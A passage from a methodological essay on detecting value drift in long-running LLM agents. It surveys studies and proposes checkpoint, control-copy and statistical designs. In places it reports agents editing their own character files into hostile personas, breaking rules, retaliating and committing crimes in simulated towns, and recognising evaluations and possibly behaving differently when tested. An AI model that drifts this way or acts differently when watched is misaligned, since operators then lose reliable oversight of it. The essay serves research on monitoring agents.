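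The follow-up, with 320 sessions, is more relevant to drift. After the task, agents wrote a short note for a future instance of themselves that would work in a different setting. The notes rarely mentioned politics but almost always described the working conditions. One by Gemini 3 Pro included the advice to "remember the feeling of having no voice". New agents then received the notes and did only the pleasant version of the job. On average, those given notes written after the tedious version still gave more radical answers.

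Of these experiments, this one comes closest to value drift as defined at the start, because the weights stayed the same, the context was new, and the agents had written the notes themselves. But it measured survey answers, and an agent that has just read about arbitrary rejections may well give answers that reflect those notes without changing how it acts. Nobody has yet tested whether such an agent would do careless work or judge an insurance claim differently. Imas accepts that the agents may be playing a role, and found signs that some knew they were being studied. The experiment also covered only one handover, so it can't show whether the attitude fades or grows as agents keep rewriting their notes.

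*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, which Mahavir Dabas and colleagues released in May 2026, measured actions instead. Its benchmark pairs a professional task with memories of the user's private life in each of 105 scenarios. In one, the agent has to choose between quick and comprehensive validation before merging a large product catalog, and it has an irrelevant memory that the user likes to skim novels. Eight models went through every scenario five times with no memories, with neutral ones and with biased ones. Between 38% and 83% of critical settings flipped to a worse value with biased memories, compared with 5% to 12% with neutral ones.

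The neutral memories match the biased ones in format, length and level of detail, so the difference between the two rates should come only from the memories' content.

Part of that effect came from shared vocabulary, such as the word "quick" appearing in both a memory and a setting. When Dabas and colleagues swapped in memories from other scenarios that shared no key terms with the task, the effect was still 85 percent as large in Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only 41 percent as large in GPT-5.4. They also found an internal direction in Llama 3.3 70B that corresponded to explicit instructions, such as to favor speed or low cost. Pushing the model the opposite way along that direction corrected 49 of 66 settings that biased memories had changed. This is strong evidence that memories can alter actions through the same mechanism as instructions.

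But the comparison starts with the memories already in place. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them for the benchmark and revised each scenario over four attempts to make GPT-5.2 drift as much as possible. The neutral baseline can't show whether an agent would write such memories unaided, or retrieve them at the wrong moment. If *f* is the share of a deployment's tool calls made with a biased memory in the context, and Δ is the biased rate minus the neutral one, the extra share of bad settings in that deployment is roughly

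f × Δ

With Δ at 0.5, this is half a percentage point if *f* is 1 percent and 20 points if *f* is 40 percent. The benchmark estimates Δ for deliberately difficult cases but does not estimate *f*. Dabas and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their results as measuring susceptibility rather than prevalence.

One of their tests comes somewhat closer to a real deployment. Another model brought up the user's preferences in conversation, and three widely used memory systems selected what to store, often dropping the personal context and recording the preference as a general rule. AI Village agents similarly kept their conclusions but not their doubts about them. Ordinary storage could therefore turn a harmless remark into a misleading memory, although the conversations in this test were designed to convey the preference.

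### Simulations with the change built in

Researchers can also study what would follow if agents' values changed, without studying how they change. In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built CIVA, a simulated community of 25 agents running on GPT-4o. Each day, the agents choose one of three factories to work in and share its output. They can also give each other resources, attack each other or merge factories. Each agent uses about one unit of resources a day and drops out when it has none left. The researchers used the prompt to strengthen or remove one of ten values from Schwartz's theory of basic human values, such as benevolence, power or tradition. They applied the change to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the agents.

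The main measure is the average population relative to its starting size:

(1/T) × Σ N_t / N_0

Here *N_t* is the population on day *t* and *T* is the number of days. The result is 0.5 if the average daily population is half the starting population.

When no agent held benevolence as a value, the community quickly collapsed. Removing tradition made the population larger. Zhang and colleagues also estimated a stable population level and a threshold below which the community tends to collapse. The difference between the two was 19.0 agents in the unmodified community, 5.4 without benevolence and 21.4 without tradition.

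They also report tipping points, such as when about 25 percent of agents lacked benevolence. But they tested only five percentages, so a tipping point is hard to distinguish from a steep slope. The design also made resources scarce. The factories' combined maximum output is 25 units a day, and their efficiency always stays below 100 percent, so they can't quite support 25 agents who each need about one unit. Benevolence might matter much less in a community with more resources.

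CIVA provides no evidence that values drift, because its agents received their values at the start and had no reason to change them. Under the same value settings, some of its communities collapsed and others survived, much as Vending-Bench's repeated runs diverged from identical starts. The collapse of a town in Emergence World therefore does not by itself show that its agents' values changed.

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) calls for more caution because its figures can look like measurements of working systems. Its best-known figure, a 42 percent loss in task success (from 87.3 to 50.6 percent), comes from 847 simulated workflows modeled on the characteristics of GPT-4 and two Claude models, and the paper labels it as projected. The "observation windows" of up to 18 months are also simulated. The results follow from the simulation's assumptions, so drift that accelerates in the simulation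 may or may not accelerate in deployed agents.

Even within the simulation, some results follow partly from the definitions. Rath sorts workflows by a stability index with twelve components, including how often humans have to intervene and how often agents agree, then compares workflows with low and high scores. Those with low scores need about three times as many interventions and have almost six times as many conflicts between agents. Such differences are expected because the index already counts interventions and disagreement. Other details are also weak evidence. For example, the category described as declining fastest loses 46 percent over 500 interactions, while the one described as most resilient loses 45 percent.

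Rath also projects that regular resets and reminders based on early behavior would prevent much of the loss. Both are reasonable to try on real agents, but their success in the simulation is no evidence that they would work there.

### A month on Moltbook

Moltbook opened on January 27, 2026, as a forum where agents post, comment and vote while humans can only watch. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers 148,335 agents from the forum's first month, with about 1 million posts and 3.2 million comments. That is far more agents than in any of the deployments, but there is little data on each one, with an average of seven posts per agent.

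Many agents have a public description of their character and interests. Feng and colleagues used embeddings to measure how similar each agent's posts and comments were to its own description. Among agents that stayed active for at least seven days, the average similarity, calculated over everything they had written so far, fell from 0.509 after the first day to 0.476 after the seventh. The researchers interpret this as drift away from the agents' declared interests.

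However, the median similarity between posts and comments and the descriptions of random agents was 0.4907, so the agents were only about 0.02 above the random level on their first day. Because they barely followed their descriptions to begin with, they had little to drift away from.

The forum's content also changed drastically. Posts for a token-trading scheme, all in a fixed technical format, made up 57.2 percent of all posts and 96 percent of those on February 9. Unless an analyst removes them, these posts could lower the average similarity even if no agent's interests had changed.

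Feng and colleagues also found that after their most popular post, agents tended to post more and stray further from their descriptions. They suggest that upvotes caused both changes. That is possible, but anything else that changed over the month could also explain the difference between an agent's earlier and later posts. Popular posts may also differ from unpopular ones in ways that predict what an agent writes next. To isolate the effect of approval, researchers would have to give extra upvotes to randomly chosen posts.

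Other work on Moltbook suggests more stability. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that the network's average content settled quickly, while individual posts remained diverse. This counts against the idea that agents left together inevitably converge. It doesn't show that individual agents were stable, because the average can stay the same while some agents become more interested in a topic and others less.

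*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), summarizing earlier research, describes Moltbook agents as slow to change in response to social feedback. Their behavior depends mostly on SOUL.md, a file that sets out their character. Some agents have permission to edit this file, and the summary mentions documented cases in which editing led to personality drift and hostile behavior. Emergence World's agents could similarly rewrite their own "soul". Such cases show that self-editing can lead to drift, but not how many agents with that permission drift this way.

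The agents' owners can also edit the file or tell an agent what to post. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) tries to separate human influence from behavior that emerges among the agents, and it covers 14 days. In that period the platform had a security breach on January 31, restarted on February 3 and, by the paper's account, had largely wound down by February 6. The burst of token posts came three days later. Any trend across these dates could reflect the restart, the departure of owners or the token scheme.

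*Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) asked owners in interviews whether they had changed how they instruct their agents. If the answers included dates, an analyst could at least exclude the agents whose instructions had changed.

### From a mechanism to a frequency

The controlled experiments are better than Moltbook for identifying causes because the researchers chose each agent's history. The experiments differ in where that history came from and whether its effect could last.

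| Study | Source of the agent's past | Length of a run | Does the change outlast the context? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arike and colleagues | The agent's own trades | Up to 74 simulated quarters | No |
| Menon and colleagues | Another model's trades, or the agent's own | Up to 52 steps | Unknown |
| Imas | The agent's own work, then a note | One document, then one handover | Yes, in survey answers |
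| Dabas and colleagues | Memories written for the test | One tool call | Yes, while the memory store keeps them |

None of these runs resembles weeks of work. The tasks also make drift unusually easy to see. The traders had to choose between two incompatible goals, whereas a shopkeeper can please customers and still make a profit. A mechanism that produces drift when goals conflict may have little effect when they overlap. It could also have more effect in a long deployment, where an agent rereads and rewrites the same note hundreds of times.

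These designs do not show how often a mechanism operates. Suppose that one agent in 200 writes a harmful note in its first month of ordinary work, and that the note reliably changes its choices. An operator who runs ten agents for a month has only about a 5 percent chance of seeing the effect. An experimenter who supplies the note will see it almost every time, and would get the same result if half of all agents wrote such notes in ordinary work.

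## How to redesign these deployments so that drift can be detected

An operator can save copies of the agents during a deployment and test them elsewhere. This combines the comparison groups of the experiments with the histories that agents create for themselves in deployments.

Alisch, Murthy and colleagues have come closest to this in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026). They put 50 agents with different personas on three simulated social platforms, gave them no goals, and ran the world ten times from identical starting conditions. At eleven points over 65 hours, they saved each agent's complete state and gave the saved copy personality tests outside the running world. They mainly wanted to know which agents keep talking to each other, but much of their method would also work for detecting value drift.

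### Before the first day

The first step is to keep the model and the scaffold unchanged for the whole run. This is difficult with a commercial model, because the vendor can update it without changing its name. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, compared agents that had talked to each other with agents that had not. Their DeepSeek runs used different model identifiers with and without conversation, and they have no record of the exact versions. Any difference between those runs could come from the model rather than the conversation. Alisch and colleagues ran an open-weight model on their own hardware and pinned it by digest, a code computed from a file's contents that changes if the file does. They did not fix the random seeds, so their ten worlds could still diverge by chance.

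The operator also writes down the measure and the smallest change that matters. In the snack shop, the measure could be the share of a fixed set of discount requests that the agent grants, and the smallest change could be ten percentage points. Without such a plan, the operator can too easily search a month of logs for something that changed. Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, wrote one before testing how well one model can use another model's notes. They stored four planned tests and a five-point threshold in a digitally signed version of their files, so others could check that the plan hadn't changed. They chose the sample size using twelve trial histories, which they left out of the results.

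Even a sensible plan can miss changes that cancel out in an average. In their study, one of the planned tests averaged both directions of a swap between two models and fell short of the threshold, although accuracy had risen by 9.91 points in one direction and fallen by 13.28 in the other. Drift could cancel out in the same way if half of the agents became more generous and half became stricter. The plan should therefore cover how far apart the agents end up as well as their average.

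### Checkpoints and copies

The scaffold saves a checkpoint once a week. In the study by Alisch and colleagues, each checkpoint contained an agent's persona prompt, memory store, conversation history and sampling settings. A deployment that runs a shop would also need to save its stock, prices and open orders. From each checkpoint, the tester starts an aged copy with everything the agent has written so far. The tester runs it alongside a frozen control, which has only the notes from day one, and a fresh copy, which has no notes.

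Every copy then faces the same situations, many times each, with its memory set to read-only. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to track how well agents remember things over 50 to 200 sessions. At each checkpoint, the agents can read from memory to answer test questions but cannot write to it, so no copy remembers an earlier round of testing and the tests leave nothing in the deployed agent's memory.

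Suppose the copies grant these shares of the test requests:

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged copy | 22% | 25% | 36% | 40% |
| Frozen control | 22% | 22% | 30% | 30% |
| Fresh copy | 20% | 20% | 28% | 28% |

The aged copy's grant rate is 18 percentage points higher in week four than in week one. The fresh copy, which serves as the frozen control, has no past, so its rate should vary only by chance. Its 8-point jump in week three means that something in the model or the scaffold changed, perhaps through an unannounced update. The other 10 points are the aged copy's lead over the control, and they come from notes it wrote after day one. This lead counts as value drift only if it appears with a cleared context and again at later checkpoints.

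Some test situations should be unrelated to the deployment, to show how far a change extends. *Shachi* (2025) moved agents from a simulated social network to a test of cognitive biases without clearing their memories. These agents showed a stronger preference for immediate rewards and for their own group. The experiment was run only three times, so the result is tentative, but it is a reason to include such tests.

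A village or town deployment also needs copies of its agents that work alone, to help show whether drift comes from social influence. Zheng and colleagues had groups of eight agents, all copies of one model, talk for 30 rounds about how to divide a $10 million community budget. Afterwards, the agents' answers to a personality questionnaire had shifted more than those of agents that got the same briefing but did not talk. The difference was 0.917 points in total over five traits, or about 0.18 points per trait. Agents that spent the same number of model calls thinking by themselves also shifted, by 0.688 points more in total than the agents that only got the briefing. So about three-quarters of the effect appeared without conversation, and the remaining quarter was small enough to be chance.

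### Exchanging memories

If an aged copy has drifted, the tester can swap memories between copies to see whether the change moves with them. Swapping everything the agents have stored would prove little in an isolated test, because the recipient would have the same weights and prompts as the donor and so would effectively be the donor. The tester can learn more by moving one part at a time, such as the memory store, the recent conversation or the self-written character file. In a separate run, the recipient should get neutral notes of the same length, to show what adding any text would do.

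The share of a change that travels is

(recipient after exchange − recipient before) / (donor − recipient before)

Alisch and colleagues gave the memories of one strongly authoritarian agent to twenty others, which kept their own personas. On a scale of distance from the average agent, ordinary agents scored 0.187, the authoritarian agent 0.898 and the recipients 0.604. So about 59 percent of the difference between the ordinary agents and the authoritarian one transferred with the memories [(0.604 − 0.187) / (0.898 − 0.187)].

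All twenty recipients had the same extreme donor, so other donors might give a different figure. The donor had also written its memories in the character of an authoritarian, so the memories reflected its original persona as well as its experiences. A drift study avoids this problem because the donor and recipient start with the same persona.

Swapping two agents' states in a running world can separate the effects of an agent from those of its circumstances. Alisch and colleagues swapped the memories and conversation histories of two active agents, Leonard and Jacquelynn, and restarted the world for 24 hours. The account that received Leonard's state sent 1,148 direct messages and replies, compared with 53 without the swap. Leonard's regular partner also switched from addressing Leonard's old account to addressing the new one. But the swap did not change whom each account followed, and what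 each account saw still depended on that. Researchers could swap two shopkeeping agents in the same way. If one agent has become unusually generous to customers and the generosity follows its notes to the other shop, the agent has probably drifted, but if the generosity remains at the original shop, the customers there are the more likely cause.

The tester can also look for the notes responsible by transferring half of them, then half of whichever half reproduces the drift, and so on. With 1,000 notes, this takes about ten rounds if a single note causes the drift. It works less well if several notes have the same effect, because then both halves can reproduce the drift. This may be common, since in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* even a small fraction of biased memories could produce nearly the full effect.

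### Scoring without dates

The tester shuffles the replies and hides their dates and labels before anyone scores them, as with the AI Village's logs. A simple scoring rule is best where one exists. For discounts, a program can compare the price in the reply with the list price. Zhu and colleagues similarly score every answer against a key, without a language model as judge.

Some measures need judgment, such as whether a refusal was rude. Asking the same model to rate each reply ten times adds little, because the model tends to repeat its mistakes. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that, on one benchmark, ten ratings carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. A better approach would be to have people score a random sample of replies and to check whether the model's errors differ between early and late ones.

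### A pair of shops

To apply the design to a shop, the operator starts two shops from the same checkpoint, with the same stock and scripted customers who ask for the same things in the same order. In one shop the customers press hard for discounts, and in the other they accept the first answer. After four weeks, the operator gives both agents and a fresh copy the same test requests, then swaps the two shops' notes. If the agent from the high-pressure shop grants more requests, and after the swap the agent that now has its notes is the more generous one, customer demand on the day can't be the explanation.

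The main remaining alternative to drift is that the agent has learned something about its customers. In the high-pressure shop, customers may in fact leave if they don't get a discount, and the agent may have noticed. To test this, the tester can state in each test request that the customer will buy at full price. An agent that still offers a discount is probably not doing so to keep the customer, although it might distrust the statement.

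Scripted customers also can't tell each other which tricks work, so the two shops can't reproduce a cycle in which a generous agent attracts bolder customers, who then make it more generous. Reproducing that cycle would require customers with their own memories, but those customers would make the two shops harder to compare.

### A village with several copies of each model

The AI Village ran 27 agents in August 2026, almost all on different models. With 20 agents, it could instead run five separate rooms with the same four models in each, and give all rooms the same goals at the same time. Each model would have five instances, each with its own memory and its own peers. The operators would observe fewer models but could learn whether a habit comes from the model or from one instance's history. Drift could still go unseen with only five instances per model. If each Gemini instance has a 20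 percent chance of coming to believe that it is trapped, there is a 33 percent chance that none of the five will (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

Testing saved copies without the other agents in the conversation shows whether a change lasts once their messages stop. It doesn't rule out that several instances changed because they had the same experience. All five rooms use the same internet, so if Google's login page fails for a week, every Gemini may write notes about broken tools. The same complaint from five instances would then look like a tendency of the model, even though they had all reacted to one outage. Agents in different rooms could also find each other's websites or email the same people, and the rooms would then no longer be independent.

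### Repeated towns with neutral roles

To test for drift in a simulated town, the operator needs at least eight runs. Agents keep their memories as usual in four runs, and in the other four the scaffold restores every agent's day-one memory each morning. Agents have roles such as engineer and librarian, but no instructions to provoke others or transform themselves, and they gain no influence by punching anyone. The operator also switches off live weather and news, which Emergence AI's platform allows, so that towns with the same model and memory rule differ only through the model's randomness.

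The two kinds of town will probably have different crime totals even if no agent's values change. Agents that forget each day's events may lose track of their credits and promises, and poorer agents have more reason to steal. Crime totals alone therefore can't show whether values drifted. To find out, the tester has to take agents from both kinds of town at the same checkpoint and put them in the same situation, with the same balance and neighbors. For agents that died, the tester uses the last checkpoint before death, so that the deaths don't change which agents get tested.

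The remaining rival explanation is again that the agents learned something true about their surroundings. An agent from a violent town has good reason to expect another attack, so it may hit first without valuing violence any more than before. Telling the agent that it has moved to a peaceful town would help rule this out, if the agent believes it.

### How many towns are enough

Because each town is one replicate, the tester can summarize it by one number, such as the share of test situations in which its agents retaliate, and compare those numbers across towns. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives this as the safe default for independent runs.

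With so few numbers, the tester can use a permutation test. Suppose three towns have normal memory and three have restored memory. If memory makes no difference, all 20 ways of dividing the six numbers between the two groups are equally likely. In the two most extreme, the towns with normal memory have either the three highest numbers or the three lowest. The two-sided p-value therefore can't be smaller than 2/20, or 0.10, however large the effect is.

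| Towns per condition | Ways to divide them | Smallest possible p |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |

Zheng and colleagues ran into this limit when they switched off part of their agents' memory system. Conversation still had a large effect, but with three runs per condition the p-value was 0.10, and they present the result as exploratory.

Four towns per condition is the smallest number that could work, and more would be much better. With four, every town in one condition has to score higher than every town in the other, because the next-best result gives a p-value of 4/70, or 0.057, which is above the usual 0.05 cutoff. If the scores in each condition follow a bell curve with the same spread, the true averages must be nearly three standard deviations apart for an 80 percent chance of complete separation.

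Adding agents to a town doesn't solve the problem. The design effect, which Leslie Kish introduced for surveys in 1965 according to *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), shows why. If the correlation between agents of the same town is 0.5, the design effect for ten agents is

1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5 = 5.5

Ten agents in one town then provide as much information as 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8, independent agents. Increasing the number in that town to a hundred would raise this to only 1.98, while two towns of ten agents each would provide as much information as 3.6 independent agents.

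The assumed correlation of 0.5 may be too pessimistic. Zheng and colleagues measured correlations between −0.079 and 0.129 in their groups of eight. At 0.129, ten agents would provide as much information as about 4.6 independent ones. But those agents only discussed a budget for 30 rounds, while the agents of a town may live through the same fires and elections for two weeks, which could raise the correlation. Operators should measure the correlation in their own towns, which requires running several.

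Shops that come in pairs allow a different calculation. If history makes no difference, either shop of a pair is equally likely to end up more generous. With *n* pairs, the smallest possible two-sided p is 2 / 2ⁿ, which is 0.063 for five pairs and 0.031 for six. To plan for a change of a given size, the tester can use a formula that *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) applies to a different kind of experiment:

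smallest detectable change = (t₀.₉₇₅ + t₀.₈₀) × s / √n

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the differences between paired shops, and the two *t* values, for the usual 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power, come from the t distribution with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom. If *s* is 8 percentage points, eight pairs can detect a change of about 9 points, which is enough for the ten-point threshold in the snack shop. Detecting a five-point change would take 23 pairs.

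Existing simulations suggest that results from a small number of runs can be misleading. Alisch and colleagues first ran one world with the model Llama 4 Scout. Pairs of agents that expressed similar, strong emotions at first contact settled into regular contact at 1.39 times the usual rate. Over ten worlds, the figure was 1.04, indistinguishable from no effect. In their main experiment, 23 pairs formed lasting ties in at least four of ten worlds, when about 12 would be expected by chance. They could not detect this effect in random sets of five of those worlds. *The Energy Society* (2026), a study of cooperation among agents under survival pressure, used five runs per setting, and many of its results varied widely between runs.

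### When the behavior is rare

Serious misconduct may be so rare that a doubling is hard to see. In Emergence World's mixed town, the Claude agents broke the rules in about 0.04 percent of their actions. To detect a rise to 0.08 percent with 80 percent power, the number of actions needed in each condition is roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.0004 × 0.9996 + 0.0008 × 0.9992] / 0.0004² ≈ 59,000

The tester would expect about 24 violations in one condition and 47 in the other. The two Claude agents took 8,168 actions in the whole run, so each condition would need more than seven such towns. If violations come in bursts of three, as in Kade's quarrel with Flora, each condition would need about 22 towns.

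A tester can use fewer resources by putting saved copies of an agent directly into a situation that invites the behavior, such as one in which a neighbor has just burned down the agent's house for the second time. If a fresh copy retaliates in 20 percent of replays and the aged copy in 40 percent, about 80 replays of each would usually be enough to detect the difference. Replays show what one agent would do if provoked, but the operator still needs the long run to measure how often agents are provoked.

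### Practical objections

Agents may recognize that they are being tested. In late 2025, agents in the AI Village often assumed they were in an evaluation. An aged copy might spot an artificial customer more easily than a fresh copy would, because it has months of notes about real ones. This is a bigger problem than repetition, since the copies don't remember earlier tests. If the aged copy then behaves more carefully, testers could mistake this for drift or miss real drift. Building the tests from real requests in the logs helps. Testers should also count how often each copy mentions being tested in its reasoning, and compare the copies on the situations where neither does. Some agents may notice a test without mentioning it, so these steps reduce the problem but don't remove it.

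A copied agent also can't repeat past conversations with real people. Once it answers a recorded message differently, the rest of the conversation no longer fits, so only its first reply is strictly comparable. In a live shop, the frozen control could draft a reply to every real request without sending it. The operator would then have each copy's answer to the same first message under exactly the same conditions. To compare whole conversations, the operator could randomly assign new customers to the aged agent or the frozen control, with a shared record of stock and sales. However, customers talk to each other, so the two groups wouldn't stay completely separate.

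Vendors sometimes retire a model in the middle of a deployment. When that happens, Emergence AI plans to document the closest available successor, which helps others rerun the study but doesn't preserve the comparison. The new model may read the old notes differently, as Goyal and Ray found, and it may also pick up its predecessor's habits. In *New Model, Old Habits* (2026), models that took over partway through a series of sessions reasoned more like their predecessors than they otherwise did. An operator should finish all tests on the old model while it is still available, then start a new series, with a new fresh copy, when the successor takes over.

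Keeping the raw history as well as the agent's notes is also worthwhile. Goyal and Ray tried to repair notes after a model swap so that the new model did at least 90 percent as well as it did with its own notes. They failed in all 48 cases when they worked only from the existing notes, but with the raw history they succeeded in 34 of 48 cases in one of the directions they tested. Open-weight models avoid retirement because anyone can keep the files, but they may not drift in the same way as the commercial models most of these deployments used.

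Cost estimates vary enormously with the model and the number of actions. According to *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026), a single run of a society with a thousand agents can cost tens of dollars and take tens of hours. At that price, almost anyone could afford to run eight towns. Alisch and colleagues used 32 H100 graphics processors for their ten worlds, which ran for about 700 hours in total. If only one world had run at a time, they would have used 22,400 processor-hours, which would cost about $45,000 at an assumed $2 per hour. The worlds shared the machines, so the real figure may be lower.

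An operator with a fixed budget would often learn more from eight towns on a cheap model than from one town on an expensive one. *SocioVerse2* (2026) reports only one run for each of its three forecasting cases because repeating them would exceed a typical research budget. But *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) used 30 independent runs of a simulated technology forum, each covering 30 days.

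Operators can also save money by running one town for three weeks and then continuing it as eight separate copies for the fourth. This takes 11 town-weeks, while running eight separate towns for four weeks each takes 32. But the copies share their first three weeks, so comparing them shows how much the fourth week depends on chance, not whether another town would have reached the same point.

### A minimum for a single run

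Many operators will only ever run one shop or one village. They can still do much better than Project Vend or Emergence World did, at little extra cost:

- Before the start, write down one main measure, the smallest change that matters and about 30 test situations.
- Save a checkpoint every week, including the exact prompts and the raw history.
- Log every change to the model, prompt, tools and memory system with its date, and repeat the tests before and after it.
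- Test the aged copy and a fresh copy at the start, in the middle and at the end, with locked memory and ten replies per situation.
- Record how often the behavior could have occurred as well as how often it did.
- Shuffle the replies and score them without dates.
- Publish the test results even if nothing changed, and say that there was only one run.

The tests require 1,800 replies (30 × 10 × 2 × 3). Gemini 2.5 Pro has taken about 19,000 computer actions per month in the AI Village, so the tests would add little to a deployment of that size.

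A single run that meets this minimum can show that one agent drifted, if the operator rules out that the agent had only learned new facts. But it can't show how often such drift happens or which experiences usually cause it.

Operators could partly make up for this by using the same test situations. If six companies each ran one shop and compared an aged copy with a fresh one, and all six aged copies had become more generous, the two-sided p-value would be 0.031, the same as for six pairs of shops in one laboratory. The companies' models, customers and products would vary, so a shared direction would be harder to attribute to any one setup. However, the companies would have to agree to publish before they saw their results, or those that found no change might never report it.
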